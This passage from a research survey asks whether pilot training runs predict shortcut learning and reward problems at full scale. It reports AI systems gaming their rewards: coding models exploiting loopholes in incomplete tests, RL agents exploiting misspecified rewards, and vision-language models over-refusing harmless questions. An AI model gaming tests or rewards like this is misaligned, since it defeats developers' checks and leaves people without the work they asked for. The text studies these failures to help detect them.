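With $\eta = 0.05$ and $w_0 = 0.01$, this comes to about 250 steps if 10% of the examples are conflicts, 1,200 if 1% are, and 8,100 if 0.1% are. Real networks may not match these numbers. In one simulation with ten neurons and 10% conflict examples, the shortcut still strongly suppressed the core feature in the last phase of training. With a larger share of conflict examples, several neurons learned the core feature around step 500, but the network also kept the shortcut.

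A brief pilot on this task would find the shortcut but could not show whether a longer run would overcome it, because just after the shortcut takes over, a network that will later learn XOR looks much like one that won't. The outcome depends on the share of conflict examples, which the developer can count in the data once the pilot has revealed the cue. If 5% of the cows stand on beaches, a longer run has some chance of learning the animal's shape, but the developer should probably not rely on that if only one cow in 100,000 does.

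A pilot run can also be too short to reveal the shortcut. The number of steps before the model relies mainly on the shortcut is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a pilot with a tenth of the learning rate needs about ten times as many steps to reach the same point.

### Evidence for a shared order

The theorem concerns one artificial task. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) studied ordinary photographs in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They trained many copies of the same network from different random starting points and, after each pass through the data, recorded the fraction of copies that classified each image correctly. Throughout training, for most ImageNet pictures, either nearly all of the 27 copies of ResNet-50 were right or nearly all were wrong. If the copies had learned independently, about half of them would have been right on a typical image when accuracy was 50%.

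Each image's score is the average of that fraction over all the passes, so a high score means the networks learned the image early. ResNet-50's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of DenseNet, another convolutional network, and 0.87 with those of AlexNet, an older design with nearly twice ResNet-50's error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Networks trained on separate random parts of the data also learned a common test set in almost the same order, which is encouraging for pilots that use a sample of the full data.

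The images alone don't determine this order. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. The networks shared no order when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, or when they used two artificial datasets that the networks could learn.

These results are about the order in which networks learn to classify examples, which is only indirect evidence about the features they use. A network that detects grass will learn to classify cows on grass earlier than cows on beaches, but a network may learn blurred pictures late whatever feature it uses. Two networks could also learn the same pictures early by using different cues that happen to occur together.

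Language models of different sizes also seem to go through similar stages. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared training snapshots of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They matched the snapshots by perplexity, a measure of loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. At equal perplexity, models of different sizes made similar predictions for individual tokens and had similar accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks.

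A short run of a large model may resemble a longer run of a small one. But a pilot run normally ends at a higher perplexity than the full run, so it resembles an early stage of the full run rather than the finished model.

The main exception Xia and colleagues found resembles a shortcut more than their other measurements do. They subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's to generate text to which the smaller model assigned a higher probability than the larger one did. After "Fortunately, the day wasn't all", this method produced "that great", which is fluent but contradicts "Fortunately". The larger model alone continued with "bad".

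All the models became better at predicting such texts early in training. The smallest one stayed at that stage, while the larger ones later gave these texts lower probabilities. Perplexity on ordinary text predicted behaviour less well here than elsewhere, so matching a pilot and a full run by average loss might miss the differences a developer is looking for.

These snapshots come from interrupted runs, so they may be limited evidence about complete short runs. But if the learning rate fell during training in the usual way, a small model near the end of its schedule behaved like a large model partway through its own. That would suggest the learning rate schedule made little difference to most of these measurements.

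Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including models with two non-transformer architectures. Early in training, the models' predictions were closest to the overall frequency of each word. Later they were closest to its frequency after the preceding word, then after the preceding two words, and so on. The order was the same at every size, but larger models moved further away from the simplest statistics.

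Word frequency is a legitimate clue for predicting the next word, so this study is not about shortcuts. Frequency becomes a shortcut if, for example, a model answers a question by choosing the more common word. A very short pilot would probably show more of this problem than the full run, especially if the full run used a large model.

### From surface cues to grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, come closer to the comparison a developer needs. They pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. Each model had a separate run with a warm-up period proportional to its planned length, although a run could end early if the model stopped improving. They also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

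They then fine-tuned every model on sentences in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one task, every positive sentence had its main verb in the "ing" form and had "the" before "a". In the test sentences, the two features predicted different labels. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks.

A model might follow the surface feature only because it can't detect the grammatical one. To rule this out, Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data where a single feature determined the label. Most models did almost perfectly, even after little pretraining, although two of the grammatical features were hard for models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words. The researchers left out results for features that a model had failed to learn. So in most cases, the models could use the grammatical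 feature well before they began to follow it instead of the surface feature.

To measure how strong the preference was, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the fine-tuning data with conflict examples labelled by grammar. The table converts their results to numbers per 10,000 examples.

| Words of pretraining text | Conflict examples per 10,000 at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The shift was still incomplete at 100 |
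| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | The shift was already under way at 0 |

Without any conflict examples, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer preferred surface features overall. RoBERTa-base, pretrained on 30 billion words, often preferred grammar but still followed the surface feature much of the time. The preference therefore shifts partly toward grammar somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

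The results also depend on the cue. Most models favoured grammar over sentence length even without conflict examples, but they strongly favoured title case over grammar. When the surface cue was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually followed grammar.

A developer who used a model pretrained on 100 million words to predict the behaviour of RoBERTa-base would correctly conclude that title-style capitalisation is a danger and sentence length mostly isn't. They would overestimate the importance of the presence of "the" and the number of conflict examples needed. When capitalisation competed with irregular past-tense verbs, the 100-million-word models needed 100 conflict examples per 10,000 to follow grammar reliably, while RoBERTa-base needed 10. Overestimating the number of conflict examples is fairly harmless, since a correction strong enough for the shorter run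 would also have been strong enough for the longer one.

The amount of text may not explain the whole trend. The researchers chose the model size separately for each amount of text, and considered smaller models to avoid overfitting small datasets. RoBERTa-base has the largest size they considered, and it also learned from additional sources, such as news. The comparison also varies the amount of distinct text, whereas a developer could change only the number of training steps.

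### The learning rate can imitate a change in length

Developers who shorten a training run often change its learning rate too, which can itself alter how much a model relies on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier at different learning rates. Higher rates, up to the point where training became unstable, consistently led the networks to rely more on core features. The pattern appeared in artificial datasets and in CelebA and Waterbirds.

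In one of the datasets, Colored MNIST, the colour of each handwritten digit matches its label in 97.5% of the training images. The researchers tested the networks on images in which colour no longer predicted the digit. The accuracy gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 percentage points for a simple fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. A pilot with the simple network would have made the learning rate look unimportant. The larger gaps in larger networks also complicate comparisons of model size that use a single learning rate, as Pham and colleagues did within each series of networks, because a rate that suits one size may not suit another.

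Barsbey and colleagues agree that networks learn the shortcut first at any learning rate. They argue that a high rate then makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in the shortcut's answers. With the usual loss, this confidence makes conflict examples dominate the training signal.

A simplified case with two classes shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are conflicts and the network always gives the shortcut's answer with log-odds $m$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{m})$ on a conflict example and $\log(1+e^{-m})$ on any other. Conflict examples account for about 10% of the total loss at $m = 1$ and 95% at $m = 5$.

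This fits the XOR analysis, in which the opposing pushes on the shortcut cancel at log-odds of about 3.7 when 2.5% of examples are conflict examples. A network with a high learning rate may overshoot this value, and it then gets a net push away from the shortcut. With a low learning rate, the network might instead keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. In the experiments, networks also did better on the unbiased test if conflict examples made up a larger share of the loss at some stage. This correlation supports the explanation, but the researchers did not control the share of the loss independently.

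Most of these networks trained at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly, so the number of steps varied between runs. The results therefore compare fully trained networks and don't directly show what a network would learn in a short pilot run. The researchers found the same pattern with two schedules that lower the learning rate during training, so the pattern is more likely to apply to ordinary runs.

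Wang and colleagues recommend very low learning rates for ranking datasets. In a pilot run at those rates, conflict examples would probably do less to push the network away from the shortcut. The XOR analysis implies that 10,000 steps at a hundredth of the usual rate would take the network about as far as 100 steps at the usual rate.

A developer could isolate the effect of length by training complete runs of two or three lengths, with the same model size, peak learning rate and shape of schedule, and comparing their results on conflict examples. If longer runs relied less on the shortcut, that would match what happened with RoBERTa. If reliance stayed high, an even longer run might still reduce it, since some of the parity transformers followed the shortcut for more than 10,000 passes before they learned the true rule. Longer runs could also rely on the shortcut more, as happens in reinforcement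 learning when an agent gets better at exploiting a flawed reward.

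## Reinforcement-learning agents of different capability

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent can learn a proxy for the intended goal because the reward is flawed, or because another goal earned as much reward in training. A small pilot experiment is likely to err in different ways in these two cases.

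### Flawed rewards and coinciding goals

Suppose a developer rewards a cleaning robot for every piece of rubbish it picks up. The robot can get more reward by emptying the bin onto the floor and picking the rubbish up again. This reward is misspecified, because it encourages something the developer doesn't want. Now suppose the reward is for a clean kitchen, but in training all the dirt is next to the sink. The robot may learn to scrub the sink wherever the dirt is. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and it is similar to the cow classifier learning to detect grass.

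*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by how much training reward the bad behaviour earns. Under a misspecified reward, the bad behaviour scores highly, so a perfect learner would also misbehave, and a more capable agent will often be better at it. Under goal misgeneralization, the agent scores poorly when the goal it learned and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Both goals were rewarded equally in training, so which one the agent learns depends on the network, the algorithm and chance, and there is no obvious reason for the problem to get worse with size.

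A weak agent may fail a conflict test without having any proxy, simply because it gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues therefore require the agent to act competently towards some goal. If $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions it produces in the new environment, its reward there must be low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of that sequence for agents pursuing a range of possible goals and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability for policies without a goal. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions.) They tried this on a small grid. A policy that walked to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

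In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Some pilot agents will be too weak to meet either condition, so their failures are no evidence of what a stronger agent would pursue.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues kept the coin there during training, then placed it at random in the test levels. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

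An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its raw success rate can look fairly high. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

"Run to the right" and "run to the end wall" are also different goals that produce the same behavior in training. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. Since two parts of one agent learned different proxies from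 the same levels, a pilot run and a full run presumably could too.

When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin much more often, and more randomization helped further. The same approach worked less well in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brings it close to cheese that is a few squares away. In the coin game, an agent can run past a coin in the middle of a level and miss it altogether.

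Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a larger network or longer training changes the CoinRun result. The existing result shows only that an agent can still follow the proxy after 200 million training steps. In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale.

### Proxies that depend on the length of training

Some evidence about training length comes from a game in which Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best policy was to leave enough for the forest to recover. The agent learned continuously in a world that never reset.

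In a tree-harvesting experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent was at first so bad at chopping that any improvement raised its reward. Its experience therefore fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Later it learned to spare the last few trees, and eventually to harvest sustainably. A very short pilot would have shown no problem, a somewhat longer one would have shown complete deforestation, and the full run would have shown the agent recovering. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, after which further training couldn't help.

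Training an agent on short episodes, or rounds of play, can create a proxy that longer episodes would prevent. In another game, agents gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught them. They could also collect shields, which earned no points but destroyed monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on episodes of that length. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one. A developer who used 25-step episodes to save money on a pilot would wrongly expect an agent trained on longer episodes to overvalue shields too.

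### Nine misspecified rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) directly tested how an agent's size affects its behaviour when its reward is misspecified. They used simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin dosing for Type 1 diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained each agent on one of them, and scored its behaviour with a true reward for the intended outcome. To vary size, they changed the width and depth of the agents' networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

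| Environment | Flaw in the training reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health costs penalised too little | No | No |
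| COVID-19 | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply at a certain network size, while the training reward rose. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often a real reward would go wrong.

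### Cars that never merge

In one of the traffic tasks, cars from a side road merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and the rest imitate human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but the training reward is for high average speed. The two goals sound alike, and with a small network they lead to much the same behaviour, in which the agent's car merges and slightly slows the vehicles around it.

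Larger networks learn to stop the merging car. The cars on the highway then never have to slow down for it, and since there are many more of them, the average speed rises. But the passengers in the stopped car remain stuck, so the average commute gets longer.

In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the other 20 travel at 20 metres per second, and the average speed rises to 19.0, counting the stopped car as zero. Over one kilometre, each car takes 55.6 seconds if the last one merges. If it doesn't, the other 20 take 50 seconds each, but the average commute is longer if the stopped car takes more than 167 seconds.

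A developer who used a small network as a pilot would see good traffic flow and no reason to change the reward. Testing several small sizes might not help, because the behaviour changes abruptly at a size the developer may not have reached. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends can't catch every such case.

A large network that stops the car does so because this policy earns more of the training reward, not because it models the traffic badly. The small networks didn't find this policy. Larger image classifiers often did better on conflict tests because the core feature helped reduce their training loss, but here extra capacity moves the agent away from the intended behaviour because the flawed reward is higher for a different behaviour.

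The other failures are less clear-cut. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed social distancing earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. When dosing insulin, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much more of the drug that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Some patients and city governments might prefer the larger networks' policies, so calling them failures depends on accepting the researchers' true rewards.

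### When more capability did no harm

In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score, which normally comes from shooting enemies. Larger networks steered better and shot less, but they survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The two rewards turned out to agree. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting at anything.)

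The other Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. Enlarging the network did no harm under this reward, but an agent trained for more steps with what seems to be the same reward eventually did worse. The training reward and the true reward rose together at first, but then the training reward kept rising while the true reward fell. A developer who had tested only larger networks, or had run only a short pilot, would have wrongly concluded that this flaw was harmless.

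A pilot may also use simpler controls or poorer sensors than the full run. In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the true reward, while the training reward stayed about the same. In the COVID-19 simulation, giving the agent better information by testing more of the population slightly lowered the true reward. A pilot with coarser controls or less testing would therefore look safer than the full run.

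### What a small agent can still reveal

One check that takes little compute is to measure whether the training reward and the true reward rise and fall together across a pilot's episodes. For the merging cars, the two were negatively correlated, which would have been a clear warning. In most other cases, Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation even where larger agents exploited the reward. The correlation covers only the situations that the pilot's policy produces, and a larger agent may reach others where the two rewards disagree.

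A small agent can also serve as a reference. Pan and colleagues took a small or medium-sized policy that people had judged acceptable, compared its choices with those of another policy in the same situations, and flagged large differences. For the merging cars, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. They tried three measures of difference, and each did poorly on at least one task, rating a random bad policy as more different from the trusted one than a random acceptable policy less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A large difference can also mean that the bigger agent has found a better way to do the intended task.

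### Coding models that learn to pass the tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar dependence on capability in language models. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 3,200 programming problems and rewarded each answer by the fraction of automated tests it passed. The tests were incomplete and had three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers also ran a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward in the main experiment. They classed an answer as exploitation if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

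They also measured whether a model understood the loopholes. They showed it a fixed collection of programs that exploited them and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and why. The table's last column gives the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions clearly.

| Parameters | Exploiting answers at the end of training | Programs it could explain |
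|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Beigi and colleagues call this a threshold-like pattern. A pilot with the smallest model would have suggested that the loopholes hardly mattered, but two larger models exploited them in about half or more of their answers. Models from three families, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, exploited them at similar rates, 45% to 50%, so the result isn't peculiar to Qwen.

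Three sizes are too few to distinguish a sharp threshold from a steady rise, and even the smallest model scored 8%. The paper also lists a 32-billion-parameter model but leaves it out of the discussion of size. The increase from 7 to 14 billion parameters may be partly due to the choice of models. The 7-billion-parameter model's 62% matches the figure given elsewhere in the paper for a base model. The instruction-tuned version, which had been trained to follow requests, scored 74%, close to the 78% of the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model. The jump from the smallest model is too large for the choice of models to explain.

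All the models had the same training budget, and even the 14-billion-parameter model started exploiting the tests late. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12%. Sustained exploitation, which the researchers defined as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive checks, began only around step 164. A 100-step pilot of this model would have ended near its best performance on the intended task. The smallest model might also have begun to exploit the tests in a longer run.

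The questions about loopholes gave an earlier warning. The model began to recognise what the tests would accept around step 47, and how to exploit them around step 103. Snapshots that exploited the tests less than 5% of the time but did well on the questions had an average exploitation rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for snapshots that started at 15% to 30% but did badly on the questions. The very small model did not reveal the danger on either measure, even in a complete run. A developer looking for loopholes of this kind may therefore learn more from a short run of a large model, plus some questions, than from a complete run of a very small one.

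Correcting the loopholes one by one did not work well once the model had learned to look for them. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes and continued training. The model switched to the remaining loophole, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its exploits. When they instead rewarded the model for passing the complete tests, exploitation fell from 40% to 3%, but it rose to 25% within 22 steps after they restored the flawed tests. These results favour correcting the reward before the full run and starting that run from a model that has not trained on the flawed one.

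### Image models that refuse too often

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added points for mentioning details of the image. A much larger model from the same family judged which outputs exploited the reward. The table gives the percentage of outputs that did so on questions with clear labels.

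| Parameters | Form of the output only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Under every reward, exploitation fell as models got larger but never reached zero, and with the simplest reward it barely changed between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, the judge rated 54.9% of the outputs from the model trained with that reward as worse than those from the model before reinforcement learning. The lower exploitation rate therefore doesn't mean that training did little damage.

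A 2-billion-parameter pilot would have overestimated how often the largest model exploits each reward, but it would have ranked the three rewards correctly. At every size, the answer keywords made exploitation less common, and adding the image keywords made it more common again, probably because a model can mention an object without using the picture to answer the question.

The choice of algorithm could change how exploitation varies with model size. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. They trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with three algorithms that convert rewards into parameter updates differently. The exploitation rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and at 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the largest. A pilot at 2 billion parameters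 would have made DAPO look like a bad choice, although it had the lowest rate at 8 billion.

### Why the trends can run in opposite directions

The exploits differ in how hard they are to find. Any model can refuse to answer a question, whereas the loopholes in the coding tests require some knowledge of how tests work. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model has tried. If it produces an exploit with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in $N$ attempts is

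$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

As an invented example that ignores how training changes the odds, suppose training consists of 25,600 attempts, and on each one a small model has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a loophole while a large model has a one in 1,000 chance. The small model has about a 23% chance of ever finding the loophole, while the large one will find it about 26 times on average and be rewarded each time. A modest difference in skill could therefore look like a threshold. Extra capacity helps the model find the loophole here, whereas in the parity task it helped transformers learn the true rule.

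How hard a task is to solve properly also affects how often models exploit loopholes. The 14-billion-parameter coding model never passed more than about half of the complete tests, so it could still gain plenty of reward through the loopholes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested finished models on tasks where they could take shortcuts such as skipping a required check. When he made the proper solution harder but added no new shortcuts, all 13 models used shortcuts more often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate, for example, rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. If larger models find the proper solution easier, they should have less need for an exploit. Exploitation could then rise when models first become able to find a loophole and fall as they learn to solve the problems properly.

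That explanation fits the coding models better than the image models. The simplest image reward favours refusals even when a model could answer well, so skill at answering doesn't remove the incentive to refuse. Perhaps the larger models started with better answers and the same amount of training shifted them less towards refusing. The judge may also have missed subtler exploits in the larger models' answers. Yao and colleagues did not test either possibility.

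Training history can matter more than model size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same size, architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly through reinforcement learning. Thaman found exploitation rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to distrust size comparisons between models that were trained differently.

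A pilot model that doesn't exploit a misspecified reward is reassuring only if it was capable of doing so. A developer could check this by describing a known loophole to the small model and seeing whether the model can then exploit it. If it can, the model was probably just slow to discover the loophole, and a larger or longer run may well find it. If it can't, the pilot was too weak to test that part of the reward, and the developer needs a more capable one. None of these studies ran this check, and it works only for loopholes that someone has already thought of.

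## Whether networks of different size contain the same internal features

Conflict tests can reveal only the shortcuts someone thought to test. A developer could instead look inside a pilot model for features that respond to grass, watermarks or negation words. But the findings would apply to the full run only if the larger network formed the same features.

### How researchers test for shared features

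In research on how networks work internally, a feature is usually a direction in the space of a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. A network has an internal feature for grass if its activations shift in a consistent direction whenever a picture contains grass. The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks form similar internal features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) trace the hypothesis to a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues and point out that networks can be alike in several ways. Two networks might give the same outputs but compute them differently, or hold the same information in different neurons.

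Researchers can test the hypothesis by running the same inputs through two networks and looking for pairs of neurons, one from each network, that respond to the same inputs. They also compare whole layers, for example by checking whether pairs of images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers try to name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

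Many of these tests compare networks of the same size that started from different random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues chose this as the most favourable case, so networks of different sizes will probably have fewer features in common.

### Networks of different width

The most direct evidence about size comes from Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They varied only the width of their networks, using maximal update parameterization to adjust the starting weights and learning rates to each width. In most experiments, they didn't repeat the training data.

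Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical losses and gave nearly the same outputs for individual test inputs. Their internal similarity patterns also agreed, as did the attention patterns in transformers. On CIFAR-5m, a dataset of 5 million small images, a width of 128 was enough for this agreement to last through a full pass over the data. ImageNet required a width of about 512 for near-agreement over four passes, and the text dataset Wikitext-103 required about 4,000 for one pass.

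Agreement on individual outputs is better evidence about shortcuts than agreement on average loss. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, they would rely on each cue to the same degree, even if their neurons behaved differently. But Vyas and colleagues checked agreement on ordinary test inputs, where a shortcut and the core feature usually point to the same answer.

On ImageNet and language, the networks drifted apart as training continued, and the narrowest did so first. Part of the difference is due to chance, because a narrow network's outputs depend more on its random starting weights. Averaging the outputs of many networks with different seeds, called an ensemble, removes this part. If $L_N$ is the average loss of single networks of width $N$, $L_N^{\text{ens}}$ the loss of a large ensemble of them and $L_\infty$ the loss of an infinitely wide network, then

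$$L_N - L_\infty = \underbrace{(L_N - L_N^{\text{ens}})}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{(L_N^{\text{ens}} - L_\infty)}_{\text{bias of narrower width}}.$$

Vyas and colleagues found that the bias was much larger than the variance in narrow networks, and that one wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. To take invented numbers, if single narrow networks had an average loss of 3.30, their ensemble 3.25 and a very wide network 3.00, the variance would be the 0.05 removed by ensembling and the bias would be the remaining 0.25. A developer who trains many small pilot models can average out the kind of seed noise that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT, but the average will still differ systematically from a larger network.

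Vyas and colleagues trace the bias to the neural tangent kernel. Its eigenvalues, which set how fast a network learns each pattern, hardly changed with width. The patterns themselves did change, and in narrower networks more of the task fell into patterns that the network learns slowly. This partly supports the idea that a small pilot resembles an earlier stage of the full run, but because the patterns also change, slower learning doesn't explain the whole difference.

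On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, training loss after a fixed amount of training very closely followed a power law in network width. A developer could therefore extrapolate the loss from a few widths, but nobody has shown that reliance on a shortcut follows such a curve.

Agreement across widths also depends on the training method. In a small test, networks with the standard parameterization had loss curves that were not consistent across widths. When Vyas and colleagues repeated the training data many times, differences in training loss persisted even at the largest widths. When half of the labels were random, some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wide ones. Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA usually repeat their data many times, so they are closer to the repeated-data case. Vyas and colleagues also held training time fixed, whereas a full run is normally both larger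 and longer than its pilot.

### Similar neighbours at different distances

Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, more capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. If this is right, two large models might well resemble each other more than a small pilot resembles its own full run.

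Part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that greater width or depth alone can raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after random shuffling, which reflect only chance similarity. After the correction, the convergence found by measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only under a measure of shared neighbours.

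*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without specifying what is being compared and what counts as the same. It cites a proof by Kornblith and colleagues that some similarity measures generally can't distinguish one network from another. This happens when the measure ignores every invertible linear change to a layer and the layer has at least as many neurons as there are sampled inputs.

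Two networks can have the same similarity structure on one set of inputs and differ on another. A researcher would therefore have to compare a pilot and a full run on conflict images to find out whether they share a shortcut.

### A comparison of 162 vision models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs of objects. It summarised each model's similarities between the photographs as 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or for a certain colour. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 models, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54, but repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed only to about 0.84.

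A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its number of parameters ($r = 0.08$) or with its accuracy on ImageNet. Six models trained on a larger version of ImageNet also scored about the same as six trained on the usual one. Small models were therefore about as typical of the whole group as large ones. These results don't show how well a small model matches a larger model of the same design trained on the same data, which is what a developer needs to know.

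The training task had a clearer effect. Twenty-five ResNet-50 models trained on the same images for different tasks had much lower universality than the typical model. Among these, the models trained to classify objects or scenes scored higher than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. This suggests a pilot should at least use the same task as the full run.

People asked to label the dimensions described 80% of the most universal ones as wholly or partly about a type of object or a concept, and found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal. The model-specific dimensions that did make sense tended to reflect visual properties such as colour and texture, which are common shortcuts. A pilot's features for these properties may therefore be less likely to recur in the full run than its features for objects. Mahner and colleagues did not test whether any of the models used these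 dimensions as shortcuts.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

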